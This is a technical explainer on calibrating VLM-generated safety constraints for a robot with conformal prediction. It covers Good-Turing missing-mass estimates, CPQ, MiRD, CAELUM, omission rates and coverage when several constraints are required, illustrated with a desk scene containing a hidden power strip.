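CPQ has to handle two probability distributions. The counts come from π, which describes what the model outputs for a given input, and the team can sample from it as often as it likes. The distribution p describes which answer is correct. The coverage guarantee is about p, but the team sees p only through labelled calibration cases.

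### Missing mass and the Good-Turing estimate

Suppose for now that the two distributions are the same. The missing mass after t draws is the probability that the correct answer is still unseen:

θ(t) = Σ p(y) × (1 − p(y))ᵗ,

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Each term is the probability that y is correct times the probability that t draws all missed it. If four constraints have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the missing mass after ten draws is about 0.08, nearly all of it from the last two.

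The probabilities are unknown, but counts can replace them. The Good-Turing estimate, which dates from 1953, is

missing mass ≈ N₁ / t,

where N₁ is the number of answers that have appeared exactly once. To see why this works, set aside one of the t draws and compare it with the others. It is new to them exactly if its answer appears nowhere else, that is, if it is one of the N₁ single occurrences. The share of draws that would have been new in this sense is N₁/t, so this is a natural guess for the probability that the next draw will be new.

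Suppose the VLM answers the same prompt ten times for the desk with the cup, naming one constraint each time. It answers "keep clear of the laptop" five times, "keep the cup upright" three times, and "slow down near the person" and "keep clear of the lamp" once each. Two answers have appeared only once, so the estimated probability that the next answer is new, called the missing mass, is 2/10.

Ten draws are very few for this purpose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a known error bound for the estimate. With probability at least 1 − γ, it is within

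1/t + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / t)

of the actual missing mass. For t = 10 and γ = 5%, this comes to 1.7, which is no information at all about a number between 0 and 1. To bring the bound down to 0.1, one would need about 2,600 draws per scene. The bound covers the worst case and the typical error is much smaller, but a robot that relies on ten draws is relying on a rough guess. Noorani and colleagues also name noise at very low numbers of draws as a limitation, though they found the estimates stable in practice with modest budgets.

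### When another draw is worth its cost

Drawing the same number of answers in every scene wastes effort on easy scenes. CPQ has a budget for the average number of draws and tries to spend it where it reduces the missing mass most. From the formula for θ(t), one more draw changes the missing mass by

θ(t + 1) − θ(t) = −Σ p(y)² × (1 − p(y))ᵗ.

Each draw reduces the missing mass by less than the one before. The best policy is therefore to keep drawing in each scene until the next draw would reduce the missing mass by less than some cutoff, with the same cutoff for every scene. If the cutoffs differed, one could lower the average missing mass by moving a draw from a scene where it helps less to one where it helps more.

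The reduction also has an estimate based on counts, which Noorani and colleagues derived for CPQ:

reduction from one more draw ≈ 2N₂ / t²,

where N₂ is the number of answers that have appeared exactly twice. The expected value of N₂ after t + 2 draws is (t + 2)(t + 1)/2 times the sum in the formula above, and for large t the two extra draws hardly matter. In simulations with 100 possible answers, this estimate followed the true reduction closely on average and was far less noisy than subtracting successive Good-Turing estimates.

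If the ten answers at the desk had been laptop four times, upright twice, person twice, lamp once and papers once, N₂ would be 2 and the estimated reduction 4/100. An eleventh draw would be expected to lower the missing mass from 20% to 16%. With the original counts of 5, 3, 1 and 1, no answer appeared exactly twice, so the estimated reduction is zero and the policy would stop, even though the estimated missing mass is the same 20%. The same thing happens after the very first draw, when no answer can have appeared twice. A practical version therefore needs a minimum number of draws. (The inequality in the printed algorithm also points the wrong way, and would stop sampling when a further draw is most useful.)

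CPQ tries a range of cutoffs on one part of the calibration data and chooses one that keeps the average number of draws within the budget. It uses the other part to set the conformal threshold.

### From counts to a prediction set

After sampling, each drawn answer y gets the score 1 − p̂(y), where p̂(y) is its estimated probability. The "everything else" label gets the score 2 − θ̂, where θ̂ is the estimated missing mass. The prediction set contains every drawn answer whose score is at or below the conformal threshold, and it includes "everything else" if that label's score is also at or below the threshold. During calibration, a case whose correct answer was never drawn gets the score of "everything else".

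Good-Turing estimates also exist for answers that have appeared, but they are useless at the desk. The estimate for an answer seen r times depends on how many answers appeared r + 1 times, which is zero for all four constraints. In their experiments, Noorani and colleagues instead used the observed frequencies, scaled so that they and the missing mass add up to one. Multiplying each frequency by 0.8 is one way to do this:

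| Label | Draws out of 10 | Estimated probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep clear of the laptop | 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Keep the cup upright | 3 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Slow down near the person | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Keep clear of the lamp | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Everything else | 0 | 0.20 | 1.80 |

The extra 1 in the score for "everything else" ensures that this label always ranks behind the drawn answers. This follows from CPQ's objective of reaching the coverage target while using the label as rarely as possible. Noorani and colleagues prove that the score is optimal for this objective if the model's distribution is the true one, but the coverage guarantee holds without that assumption.

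Under this objective, a robot may never ask anyone about a missing hazard. With 1,000 calibration scenes, 80 of them with omissions, and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. The 920 scenes without an omission all have scores below 1, so the threshold is below 1 too, and "everything else" is never included. CPQ meets the target while missing all 80 omissions and losing the correct constraint in 19 other scenes.

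At a 95% target, the threshold is the 951st score, which lies among the omissions. The set now keeps every drawn constraint and also includes "everything else" in scenes with a high estimated missing mass. In the calibration scenes, the label covers 31 of the 80 omissions. A team that wants warnings about missing hazards must therefore set the target above one minus the omission rate or give the label a more favourable score. The guarantee holds for any score fixed in advance, but the robot will ask more questions.

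Noorani and colleagues see no use for other answers in a set that contains "everything else", since the set already counts as covering the truth. They report that CPQ removes some of these answers, although under the formula a threshold above 1 keeps every drawn answer. A safety filter should follow the formula, because a robot that suspects a hazard is missing from the set still has to keep the cup away from the laptop.

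### Experiments with CPQ

Noorani and colleagues tested CPQ on GSM8K and on two tasks from a collection of reasoning problems, naming a geometric shape from the code that draws it and working out dates. They removed the multiple-choice options, so the models had to write their own answers. They used LLaMA-3 8B for shapes and dates and Mixtral-8x7B for GSM8K, both fairly weak models by current standards. Each task had 250 or 300 problems, which they split at random into calibration and test halves 50 times.

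The first experiment started with a fixed number of draws and a simpler rule for building sets, then added the parts of CPQ one at a time. Adaptive drawing and the conformal scores both made "everything else" less frequent at the same coverage. The average budgets were 30 draws for shapes, 20 for dates and 7 for arithmetic. Adaptive drawing helped most when the budget was small, and made little difference when a fixed number of draws would already have found most of the correct answers.

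The second experiment compared CPQ with CLM and with SCOPE-Gen, a later variant of CLM. Neither method was built to include "everything else", so the team added the label to both and gave CPQ no more draws than they used. These are some of the shares of sets that included the label:

| Task and coverage target | CLM | SCOPE-Gen | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| Shapes, 90% | 77% | 93% | 76% |
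| Dates, 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |
| Dates, 90% | 63% | 92% | 72% |
| Arithmetic, 90% | 54% | 10% | 0% |
| Arithmetic, 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Arithmetic, 97% | 74% | 56% | 48% |

CPQ did much better than CLM at moderate targets. At a 90% target, that advantage disappeared on shapes and dates, though on dates CLM reached only 84% coverage and CPQ reached 90%. The comparison left out the method that predicts the number of draws, which would have been a harder test.

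In the arithmetic rows, as in the example with 1,000 scenes, a small increase in the target can make "everything else" much more common. CPQ never used the label at targets up to 90%, but used it for about one problem in six at 95% and almost half of them at 97%. A robot could likewise go from never asking about missing hazards to asking very often.

### Unseen output and unseen truth

Now suppose the VLM's ten answers at the desk are "keep clear of the laptop" six times and "keep the cup upright" four times. No answer appears exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is 0/10. The power strip is still under the papers, but none of the ten answers mentions it.

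The estimate concerns answers that the VLM has not yet given but would give with more draws. If the VLM does not recognise the strip in the image, its probability of naming the strip is zero, and a hundred more draws would produce the laptop and the cup again. An estimate of zero is then correct for the VLM's remaining output. It describes the risk of a missing hazard only if the VLM's answers have the same distribution as the truth, and in this scene they do not.

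More draws would help if the VLM named the strip occasionally. If it did so in 5% of its answers, ten draws would all miss the strip about 60% of the time, and 45 draws would find it with 90% probability. But the robot cannot tell from the counts of six and four whether to continue, because they could also come from a VLM that never names the strip.

The estimate can also be too high. If a VLM adds a different fanciful hazard to every second answer, many candidates will appear only once, even when the correct constraint has been on the list since the first draw. The "everything else" label would then make the robot ask needless questions.

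Calibration corrects for these errors on average. Each omission enters the calibration set with the score of "everything else", which is 2, the highest possible score, if the estimated missing mass was zero. In the example with 1,000 scenes, 80 omissions and a 95% target, suppose the estimate was zero in 30 of the 80. The threshold then stays below 2, and CPQ includes the label where the estimate is high but misses all 30 of these scenes along with 19 others. If the estimate was zero in 60 instead, the 951st score is 2 and "everything else" enters every set, so coverage is complete but the robot asks at every desk.

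The guarantee holds in both cases, but CPQ doesn't single out the desk with the strip in either, because every scene with an estimate of zero gets the same score for "everything else". A threshold therefore includes the label in all of these scenes or in none.

The experiments give a rough idea of how often the correct answer is missing from a set despite a low estimate of the missing mass. At the 90% target for shapes, 76% of the sets included "everything else" and therefore counted as covered, so the misses, 10% of all sets, must all have come from the other 24%. When the estimate was low enough to leave the label out, then, the correct shape was absent about four times in ten. Under CPQ's formula, the model had never produced the correct shape in these cases, because a threshold that admits "everything else" in any set also admits every drawn answer in all of them. For arithmetic at the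 95% target, the same calculation gives only about 6%.

The difference probably reflects how the models fail. Random slips in arithmetic produce scattered wrong answers, which raise the estimate, but a model that misreads a shape may give the same wrong answer every time. Nobody has measured this for constraints, but overlooking an object in an image seems closer to misreading a shape, so a low estimate would be weak evidence that a list of constraints is complete.

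### Draws that are not independent

The Good-Turing estimate assumes independent draws from the same distribution. A single prompt that asks for four different options, like KnowNo's, does not produce independent draws, because the model generates each option conditioned on the previous ones and the prompt forbids repetition. Every option appears exactly once, so the estimate is 4/4 = 1 for every scene, however complete the list is. Asking "anything else?" in the same conversation has the same problem. Independent draws require separate calls with an identical prompt and no other answers in the context.

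This creates a conflict between finding hazards and estimating how many answers remain. Ten independent draws produced only two different constraints in the second example, while the original prompt for a whole list produced four. A low sampling temperature makes repetition worse. Shahrokhi and colleagues ran most of their tasks at a temperature of 0.2, and at that setting 25 draws from GPT-4o-mini on a set of data-science programming problems gave only about five different programs. At a temperature of zero, all ten answers for the desk would normally be the same, and the estimated missing mass would be zero because of the temperature, which has nothing to do with the desk.

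The counts also depend on which answers the software treats as the same. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the Good-Turing estimate to track how much of a model's possible output has not yet been drawn. It groups texts by their wording, so paraphrases count separately and inflate the number of texts seen only once, which makes its estimates upper bounds. At the desk, "avoid the laptop" and "keep clear of the laptop" would count as two constraints.

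Merging too much is more dangerous than merging too little. Noorani and colleagues use a language model to check whether one answer implies another. Two answers match if one implies the other and the model finds no contradiction in the reverse direction, and a new answer joins a group if it matches any member. Suppose the VLM outputs "keep water away from the laptop", then "keep water away from all electrical devices", then "keep water away from the power strip". The second answer implies both of the others, so all three end up in one group. If the software then passes only the first answer in each group to the safety filter, the robot will still carry the cup over the power strip, even though the VLM's output included it.

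A team could build the candidate list with prompts designed for variety, such as Brunke and colleagues' separate questions about each object, and use independent draws only to compute a score for "everything else". The coverage guarantee would still hold as long as the team used the same procedure in every calibration scene and every new one.

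## Measuring how often the correct answer is never generated

Checking candidate lists against expert labels measures omissions more directly than counting repeated answers does. The model generates a list for each labelled scene, and the evaluator counts the lists that contain no match for the expert's label. Three 2026 papers on question answering combined such counts with conformal prediction, but none of them involves robots.

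Suppose a team has 200 labelled scenes and the VLM omits the correct constraint in 18 of them, an observed omission rate of 9%. The team wants to know what it can guarantee for the next scene.

### Eighteen omissions in 200 scenes

If the new scene is exchangeable with the 200 old ones, its probability of an omission equals the expected share of omissions among all 201 scenes. The old scenes had 18 omissions and the new one adds zero or one, so that share is either 18/201 (8.96%) or 19/201 (9.45%).

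*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses k/(n + 1) as the minimum risk level, where k is the number of omissions in n cases. MiRD (Hu and colleagues) uses the larger figure (k + 1)/(n + 1) as an upper bound on the omission rate.

The upper bound holds only on average over many calibration sets. If the true omission rate were 9%, (k + 1)/201 would fall below it in about 46% of calibration sets of this size. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their figure with confidence bounds, which hold with a chosen probability for a single calibration set. They describe their figure as tighter, but it is tighter because its guarantee is weaker. For 18 omissions in 200 scenes, the usual 95% upper confidence bound is about 13%, and a team that calibrates a robot only once should probably plan with that number.

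### The lowest target that a threshold can meet

Li and colleagues draw 20 answers per question and keep those whose confidence passes a threshold. They choose the strictest threshold for which the calibration cases satisfy

(misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the permitted error rate and the misses include both omissions and selection errors. Apart from ties, this is the same threshold that results from giving every omission an infinite score.

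With 200 scenes and a 10% target, the rule allows 19 misses. The VLM omitted the correct constraint in 18 scenes, which leaves one miss for selection errors, so the threshold has to keep the correct constraint in at least 181 of the other 182 scenes. At a 9% target, the rule allows only 17 misses, fewer than the 18 omissions, so no threshold satisfies it.

The theorem by Li and colleagues nevertheless states that coverage holds for every target at or above the minimum risk level, and 9% is above 8.96%. Their feasibility condition is therefore too weak by exactly one miss. A valid threshold exists only if ε is at least (k + 1)/(n + 1), which is 9.45% in this example. Li and colleagues say they will bound the new case's unknown contribution by one, but their printed formula omits it, and their proof then assumes that some threshold satisfies the rule.

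With 200 scenes, the mistake affects only targets between 8.96% and 9.45%, but it matters more for small calibration sets. With 19 scenes and no omissions, the minimum risk level is zero, so the theorem would guarantee even 99% coverage, even though the rule cannot be satisfied for any error rate below 1/20.

Li and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six datasets, including medical and financial questions. Their experiments could hardly have revealed the problem, because they calibrated on half of the 4,000 questions used per dataset, which made the two conditions differ by only 0.05 percentage points. Coverage typically fell short of the target when the target error rate was below the minimum risk level, and met or closely tracked it when the rate was above that level. Calibrating on 10% of the questions in one dataset instead of 50% made little difference.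 Changing the confidence score affected the size of the sets much more than their coverage, as expected of a conformal method.

A calibration set can pass even the corrected condition when the target is impossible to meet. If the true omission rate is 10% and the target is 9%, no selection from the candidate lists can meet the target, but about 28% of calibration sets with 200 scenes would contain 17 omissions or fewer and pass. The guarantee still holds on average across calibration sets, because the average includes sets for which no threshold exists, and those are counted as if the robot had kept every possible answer. A team that passes by one or two scenes should collect more scenes before relying on the result.

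### Leaving omissions out of the calibration set

ConU, a question-answering method from 2024, calibrates only on questions for which the model produced a correct answer. Azizi (2026) points out in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* that ConU also assumes every new question has a correct answer among the model's samples.

In the example, excluding the 18 scenes where the correct constraint was never generated leaves 182 of the 200. The threshold for 90% coverage is the score at rank ⌈183 × 0.9⌉ = 165, so it removes the correct constraint in 17 of the 182 scenes. The 90% applies only to scenes where the correct constraint is on the list, because otherwise it has no score to rank. Adding the 18 omissions gives 35 misses in 200 scenes, or 82.5% coverage.

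MiRD keeps all 200 scenes. It groups the sampled answers by meaning and gives each answer a score of 1 minus its group's share of the samples. In calibration, it scores the true answer the same way. If no group matches the true answer, the share is 0 and the score is 1, the maximum.

The 18 omissions therefore take the highest 18 ranks. With a permitted selection error of 10%, the threshold is the score at rank 181, and it removes the correct constraint in only one scene. (This ignores ties, which are common in practice because five samples allow only a few different shares.) The three methods compare as follows, assuming that they all use the same scores:

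| Calibration | Threshold | Correct constraints removed | All misses | Error rate promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConU | 165th of 182 | 17 | 35 | 10% of scenes without an omission |
| Li and colleagues | 181st of 200 | 1 | 19 | 10% of all scenes |
| MiRD | 181st of 200 | 1 | 19 | 18.5% of all scenes |

MiRD's 18.5% comes from splitting the misses into omissions and selection errors. If β is the upper bound on the omission rate and ε the permitted rate of selection errors, then

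P(miss) ≤ ε + (1 − ε) × β.

With ε = 10% and β = 9.45%, this is 18.5%, though strictly β should be its average over calibration sets. A simpler version in the paper's main text adds the two rates and gives 19.5%.

MiRD and the rule by Li and colleagues produce the same prediction sets here, but MiRD's bound on the error rate is almost twice as high because it counts omissions twice. Omissions enter the bound through β, but they have also raised the threshold so far that selection errors are much rarer than 10%. Li and colleagues' simpler rule is therefore better for bounding the total error rate. MiRD's separate omission figure is still useful for deciding what to improve, since more work on the threshold is pointless when 18 of 19 misses are omissions.

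### MiRD's assumption about scores

MiRD's guarantee for selection errors assumes that, if the new case has no omission, its score is exchangeable with all the calibration scores. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a stronger assumption than exchangeability of the questions. It cannot hold exactly in their construction, because exchangeable scores have the same distribution. Of the 200 calibration scores, 18 equal 1, but the new score is always below 1 because it belongs to an answer the model produced.

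This mismatch makes the sets larger, so it does not reduce coverage. Hu and colleagues offer a second argument for coverage that does not need the assumption. Adding maximal scores to ConU's calibration set can only raise the threshold, so MiRD's prediction set contains everything in ConU's set. Since ConU's set has valid coverage for cases without an omission, MiRD's set does too.

The second argument is convincing if the other 182 scores are the ones that ConU would use. That is less certain, because MiRD scores the reference answer in calibration, while the relevant score in a new case belongs to the best-supported sample that matches the reference. These scores can differ if the software groups answers with one test and judges correctness with another, as MiRD does by default. Suppose the expert's "keep clear of the power strip" joins a large group of sentences about electrical devices,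 none of which the correctness test accepts. The scene is an omission, but it gets a low score, which makes the threshold too strict.

Hu and colleagues suggest comparing the two kinds of score on calibration cases where both exist. A simpler fix would be to use the matching sample's score when there is one and the maximum otherwise, which would require only ordinary exchangeability of the scenes.

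In experiments on three question-answering datasets with up to eight models, both kinds of error and their total stayed below MiRD's bounds. This was an easy test of the omission bound because Hu and colleagues averaged over 500 random splits of the same questions. Over that many splits, the omission rate in the calibration half is on average nearly the same as in the test half, so adding a small correction to it almost certainly gives a valid bound. The selection results are more informative, though the double counting explains much of the margin.

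### More samples and stricter matching

Hu and colleagues measured the omission rate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, for different matching rules and numbers of sampled answers. Unless noted, the model is LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Matching rule | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity above 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Sentence similarity above 0.6 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
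| Sentence similarity above 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| One text implies the other | 17.8% | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| One text implies the other (70 billion parameters) | 6.9% | 5.6% | 4.5% |

With five answers and the loosest similarity cut-off, a 90% coverage target leaves almost nine percentage points for selection errors. With the strictest cut-off, even ten answers are too few to meet that target.

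Drawing more samples lowers the omission rate, but with diminishing returns. If every question were equally difficult and the draws were independent, going from five answers to ten would square the omission rate, reducing it from 13.5% to 1.8%. The measured rate was 10.1%. When the model missed a question in all of its first five answers, it also missed it in the next five about three quarters of the time. Li and colleagues found the same flattening on their datasets. A better model can help more than extra draws. Under the implication rule, the larger LLaMA omitted the answer less often with five samples than the smaller one did with 20.

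The encoder, the program that turns each sentence into numbers for comparison, can have an even larger effect. Azizi tested four encoders on the same model's answers to TriviaQA questions. The share of questions with a matching answer was 78% with the default encoder, 75% and 94% with two others, and 100% with the fourth. The fourth encoder rated almost all sentences as similar, so the answers to each question fell into a single group that matched the reference. Measured coverage was therefore 100% with one group per set, which would look perfect to anyone who didn't read the answers.

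Azizi's default rule is also lenient. It accepts an answer if any of several tests finds enough overlap with the reference, and one test requires only a ROUGE-L similarity above 0.15. This may be reasonable for short answers such as names, but it would work badly for constraints. "Slow down near the person" and "keep clear of the power strip" share only the word "the", yet their ROUGE-L similarity is 0.18. All four constraints listed for the desk would count as matches for the power strip, so the scene would not count as an omission.

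In a later check, a language model reviewed the cases that the default rule had classified as non-matches, but not all of the matches. Reviewing the matches is more important for a safety filter, because every false match counts a missing constraint as generated. Comparing the wording of two constraints is not enough to decide whether they restrict the robot's motion in the same way.

### CAELUM and the ceiling on coverage

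CAELUM, Azizi's method, has the model reword each question in five ways and answer each version ten times. CAELUM then groups the 50 answers by meaning and ranks the groups by size. A question's nonconformity score is the combined share of answers in the groups ranked ahead of the correct one, or 1 if the correct answer is not among the 50. CAELUM divides this score by a weight that grows with the model's uncertainty, so uncertain questions get larger prediction sets.

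The weight has two parts. One measures how much the answers differ between rewordings of the question, which suggests ambiguity. The other measures how much answers to the same rewording differ, which suggests missing knowledge. The balance between the parts is adjustable, but tuning it changed the average set size by only about 0.005 groups compared with using the ambiguity part alone, less than the variation between random splits.

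The ceiling on coverage mattered far more. Azizi tested three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on six datasets, with a coverage target of 90%. In 16 of the 18 combinations, coverage exactly equaled the share of test questions for which the model produced a matching answer. That share reached 90% in only two combinations. At the other extreme, one model produced a matching answer to only 21% of the questions in SimpleQA, a deliberately difficult set of factual questions, and its coverage there was also 21%.

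These results are expected when omissions are more common than the permitted error rate. The threshold then falls among the omissions' scores, and the prediction sets keep nearly every group. If omissions had received an infinite score, the threshold would have been infinite too, and the team would have noticed the problem. But CAELUM's maximum score is finite, so its sets look normal, averaging one to four groups.

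A larger model raised the maximum achievable coverage only slightly. Over all six datasets, the share of questions with a matching answer was 61% for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters and 66% with 32 billion. All of these models are small by current standards, so the exact shares are weak evidence about a frontier VLM.

### Predicting an omission before generation

If a model is much more likely to omit the correct answer for some questions than for others, a system can set those questions aside and guarantee coverage for the rest. Azizi trained a classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would produce a matching answer. Its inputs are a numerical encoding of the question, its length, the number of capitalised words and numbers, whether it mentions a year, and its first word. The conformal threshold then comes only from calibration questions the classifier accepts, and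 the guarantee applies only to new questions it accepts.

The classifier makes mistakes. Let ρ be the share of accepted questions that turn out to have an omission. Azizi's theorem states that

1 − ε − ρ ≤ coverage among accepted questions ≤ 1 − ρ.

The upper limit is the usual ceiling, applied to the accepted questions. The lower limit includes a penalty because a question whose correct answer was never generated can still score low enough to pass the threshold, even though its prediction set lacks that answer.

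Suppose a classifier trained on other scenes accepts 150 of the 200 scenes, and six of those have an omission. Then ρ is 4%, and for ε = 10%, by the theorem, coverage in accepted scenes is between 86% and 96%. The 50 rejected scenes contain the other 12 omissions, so a robot that stops or asks a person in those scenes would catch two thirds of the omissions. It would also interrupt its work needlessly in the other 38 rejected scenes.

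The penalty in the lower limit can be avoided by giving each omission an infinite score, so that it never passes a finite threshold and always counts as a miss. For a 10% target, the rule by Li and colleagues allows 14 misses among the 150 accepted scenes, so six omissions leave room for eight selection errors. Coverage in accepted scenes would then be at least 90% on average. The classifier's errors would reduce the number of selection errors allowed, but they would lower the guaranteed coverage only if ρ approached ε.

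In practice, the classifier was not accurate enough to support a 90% coverage guarantee. Azizi ran 120 evaluations across five models, six datasets and four random splits. In the 78 evaluations that used the learned classifier, coverage was 74% among accepted questions and 65% overall. The theorem's two limits imply that roughly 16% to 26% of the accepted questions still had an omission.

The classifier's average AUC in these evaluations was 0.67. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random question with a matching answer above a random question without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average is somewhat inflated because it excludes evaluations in which the AUC was below 0.55 or all the labels were the same. For those, Azizi used the true labels instead of the classifier and reported the results separately.

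A detector that also used the generated answers had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a Good-Turing estimate. When calibrated to warn of omissions, it abstained on 46% of questions, and 57% of these abstentions were justified. This signal is useful, but few people would want a robot that stopped in almost half of all rooms.

Different models tended to fail on the same questions. Any two of the three smaller models had the same outcome on about 80% to 83% of questions, compared with about 50% to 53% expected if their failures were independent. A classifier trained on one model's omissions predicted another's with an average AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.80 for the model it was trained on. Both AUCs come from questions used in training, so they do not measure performance on new ones. Still, the overlap suggests that adding a second VLM would find fewer missing constraints than its own omission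 rate implies.

For robot scenes, the classifier's inputs could include the number of objects, the amount of clutter and whether a cable is visible. But it would have few omissions to learn from. Omissions were common in Azizi's datasets, whereas at an omission rate of 9%, setting aside 30% of 200 scenes for training would give it only about five.

### Average coverage and rare kinds of constraint

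Suppose an electrical hazard is the correct constraint in ten of the 200 scenes, and all ten are among the 18 omissions. Every calculation about the 200 scenes stays the same, including the 10% error rate, but the robot has no protection from electrical hazards.

In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) measured how uneven coverage can be in image classification. They tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which rate how well each label on a list fits an image and do not write text. The list of 1,000 labels always included the correct one, so every miss was a selection error. They set the threshold on 25,000 photographs, with a coverage target of 90%, and the test images included sketches of the same 1,000 kinds of object.

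Average coverage on the sketches was about 86% for all three models, but it was below 70% for 10% to 12% of the classes and zero for the worst ones. Chance does not explain these low values, because with 50 sketches per class, almost no class would fall below 70% if true coverage were 90% in every class.

Coverage was low mainly in classes whose sketches the models had difficulty recognising. When a model's first choice was correct, the prediction set contained the correct label 97% to 99% of the time. When the first choice was wrong, this fell to between 65% and 75%, so easy classes kept the average high.

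None of Sharma and Dutta's measurements on photographs predicted which classes would fail on sketches. A class's accuracy, confidence and coverage on photographs had rank correlations of only 0.06 to 0.19 with its coverage on sketches. By analogy, a VLM that is reliable about electrical hazards in the laboratory may not be reliable about them in people's homes.

They also tried several remedies:

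- Separate thresholds for each class, calibrated on photographs, raised the worst class from about 20% to just over 50% on new photographs, but hardly helped on sketches.
- A method that adjusts the scores using unlabelled sketches restored average coverage to about 90%. The worst class stayed at zero.
- A target of 99.9% raised CLIP's worst class to 31%, with prediction sets that contained 453 of the 1,000 labels on average.
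- Separate thresholds calibrated on labelled sketches raised the worst class to about 75%, but they require labels for every class.

For robot constraints, the most promising of these is a separate threshold for each kind of constraint, calibrated on scenes like those where the robot will work. This needs far more data than a single threshold. With ten electrical scenes and a 10% target, the rule (misses + 1)/11 ≤ 0.10 allows no misses, so even one omission would make the target unattainable.

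A separate threshold for electrical constraints also affects only the ones the VLM proposes, so the omission rate for electrical hazards has to be measured on its own. Ten scenes are too few for that as well. Even if the VLM named the hazard in all ten, the true omission rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 5% would take 59 scenes without an omission.

If electrical hazards are the correct constraint in 5% of ordinary scenes, a team would have to label almost 1,200 scenes to find 59 of them. Staging them would be faster, since somebody can hide a power strip under papers on 59 different desks in a few days. The staged scenes should stay out of the main calibration set because they would make electrical hazards much more common there than in the rooms where the robot will work.

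## Scenes that need several constraints at once

The filter has to enforce every constraint that the scene requires, because a cup that stays clear of the laptop but passes over the power strip is still a danger. By contrast, a robot that has to bring somebody a soda needs only one acceptable plan. If the person likes both Coke and Sprite, either can will do.

So far, the desk in the running example has had one correct constraint. Suppose the expert names three: keep clear of the laptop, keep the cup upright, and keep clear of the power strip. The VLM proposes the same four constraints as before, of which two are correct, but the power strip constraint is still missing.

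The confidence scores also have to change. If the VLM divides its probability among the options, as in a multiple-choice question, three required constraints cannot all get more than one third. It is better to ask the VLM about each candidate separately, to see whether the scene requires it. Suppose the VLM's confidence is 0.95 for the laptop, 0.90 for keeping the cup upright, 0.60 for slowing down near the person and 0.20 for the lamp. The nonconformity scores, one minus the confidence, are then 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.80.

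### At least one, a share, or all

"Coverage" can mean several things when a scene has more than one correct constraint, and the score of the desk depends heavily on the choice:

| What the set must contain | Score of the desk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At least one required constraint | 0.05 | The laptop constraint is enough |
| At least two thirds of them | 0.10 | The laptop and upright constraints are enough |
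| All of them | infinite | The VLM never proposed the power strip |

Ren and colleagues use the at-least-one criterion in KnowNo when several plans are acceptable. This criterion is far too weak for constraints when a scene requires all of them. Suppose the VLM proposes each of three required constraints in 95% of scenes, independently of the other two. At least one of them is then on the list in 99.99% of scenes, but all three are on it in only 85.7% (0.95³).

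A required share can apply to every scene, as in the table, or to the average over scenes. For the average, a team can use conformal risk control, which replaces the count of misses with a sum of losses. Let Lᵢ be the share of required constraints that the set lacks in calibration scene i. The team chooses the strictest threshold for which

(L₁ + … + Lₙ + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

and the expected missing share in a new scene is then at most ε. With 200 scenes and ε = 10%, the losses may add up to 19.1. Omitting each of three constraints 5% of the time contributes about 10, so the target is within reach.

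However, this VLM still omits at least one required constraint in about one scene in seven, and one omission may be enough to cause an accident. The average also gives preventing a scratched lamp the same weight as preventing an electric shock, unless the team gives serious constraints more weight. For a safety filter, the right criterion is whether the VLM proposes every required constraint, at least among those that prevent serious harm.

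### The worst score in each scene

To calibrate for "all of them", a team can score each scene by its worst required constraint. If R is the set of required constraints and s(r) is the score of the candidate that matches r, the score of the scene is

S = max over r in R of s(r),

with s(r) infinite if no candidate matches r. A threshold keeps every required constraint exactly when S is at or below it, so the usual ranking argument gives the guarantee.

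As before, with 200 calibration scenes and a 10% target, the threshold is finite only if at most 19 scenes have an omission. Under the assumptions above, the expected number is about 29, and the chance of 19 or fewer is about 3%. For 90% of scenes to have a complete list, the VLM would have to propose each of the three constraints in 96.5% of scenes. With five required constraints, this rises to 97.9%.

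The 85.7% figure assumes that the VLM omits each constraint independently. If it never omitted two of the three constraints in the same scene, the share of complete lists would be only slightly lower, at 85%. If it always omitted all three or none, the share would be 95%. Clutter probably makes several omissions in one scene more likely, so the true figure may be somewhat above 85.7%.

Every prediction set, even an empty one, covers a scene that requires no constraint, so these scenes raise overall coverage. If half of the calibration scenes require no constraint, a robot can miss a constraint in 20% of the others and still reach 90% coverage overall. Calibrating only on scenes that require at least one constraint fixes this. The guarantee then applies to new scenes of this kind, even though the robot cannot identify them in advance.

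UPS, the system that chooses among sampled movements, is also designed to keep every correct option, but Yuan and colleagues count only the listed options and "none of the above" as possible answers. If the user would accept either bin and all ten samples put the cup in the left one, "left bin" is the only correct label, and a set that contains it counts as complete. This is harmless for movements because the user accepts the left bin, but a missing constraint could be the one about the power strip.

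The residual option for a list of constraints should also change from "none of the above" to "another constraint is needed", which is true whenever the list is incomplete. "None of the above" is false for the desk, since two of the four candidates are correct. If the VLM gives the new option a confidence of 0.30, the option and the whole desk both have a score of 0.70. The prediction set then covers the desk if the threshold is at least 0.70.

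### What the filter does with the set

A filter can enforce every constraint in the prediction set without asking a person, but each one leaves the robot less room to move.

In CORE, the system whose VLM writes constraints from camera images, the filter always has at least one permitted command because, as Ravichandran and colleagues point out, the robot can stand still. The same reasoning works with a separate barrier function hₖ for each constraint. If neither the robot nor the objects move, dhₖ/dt is zero, which satisfies dhₖ/dt ≥ −α(hₖ) as long as hₖ is not negative. A robot that starts in the permitted region and can stop instantly will therefore never face contradictory constraints, although it may never reach its goal.

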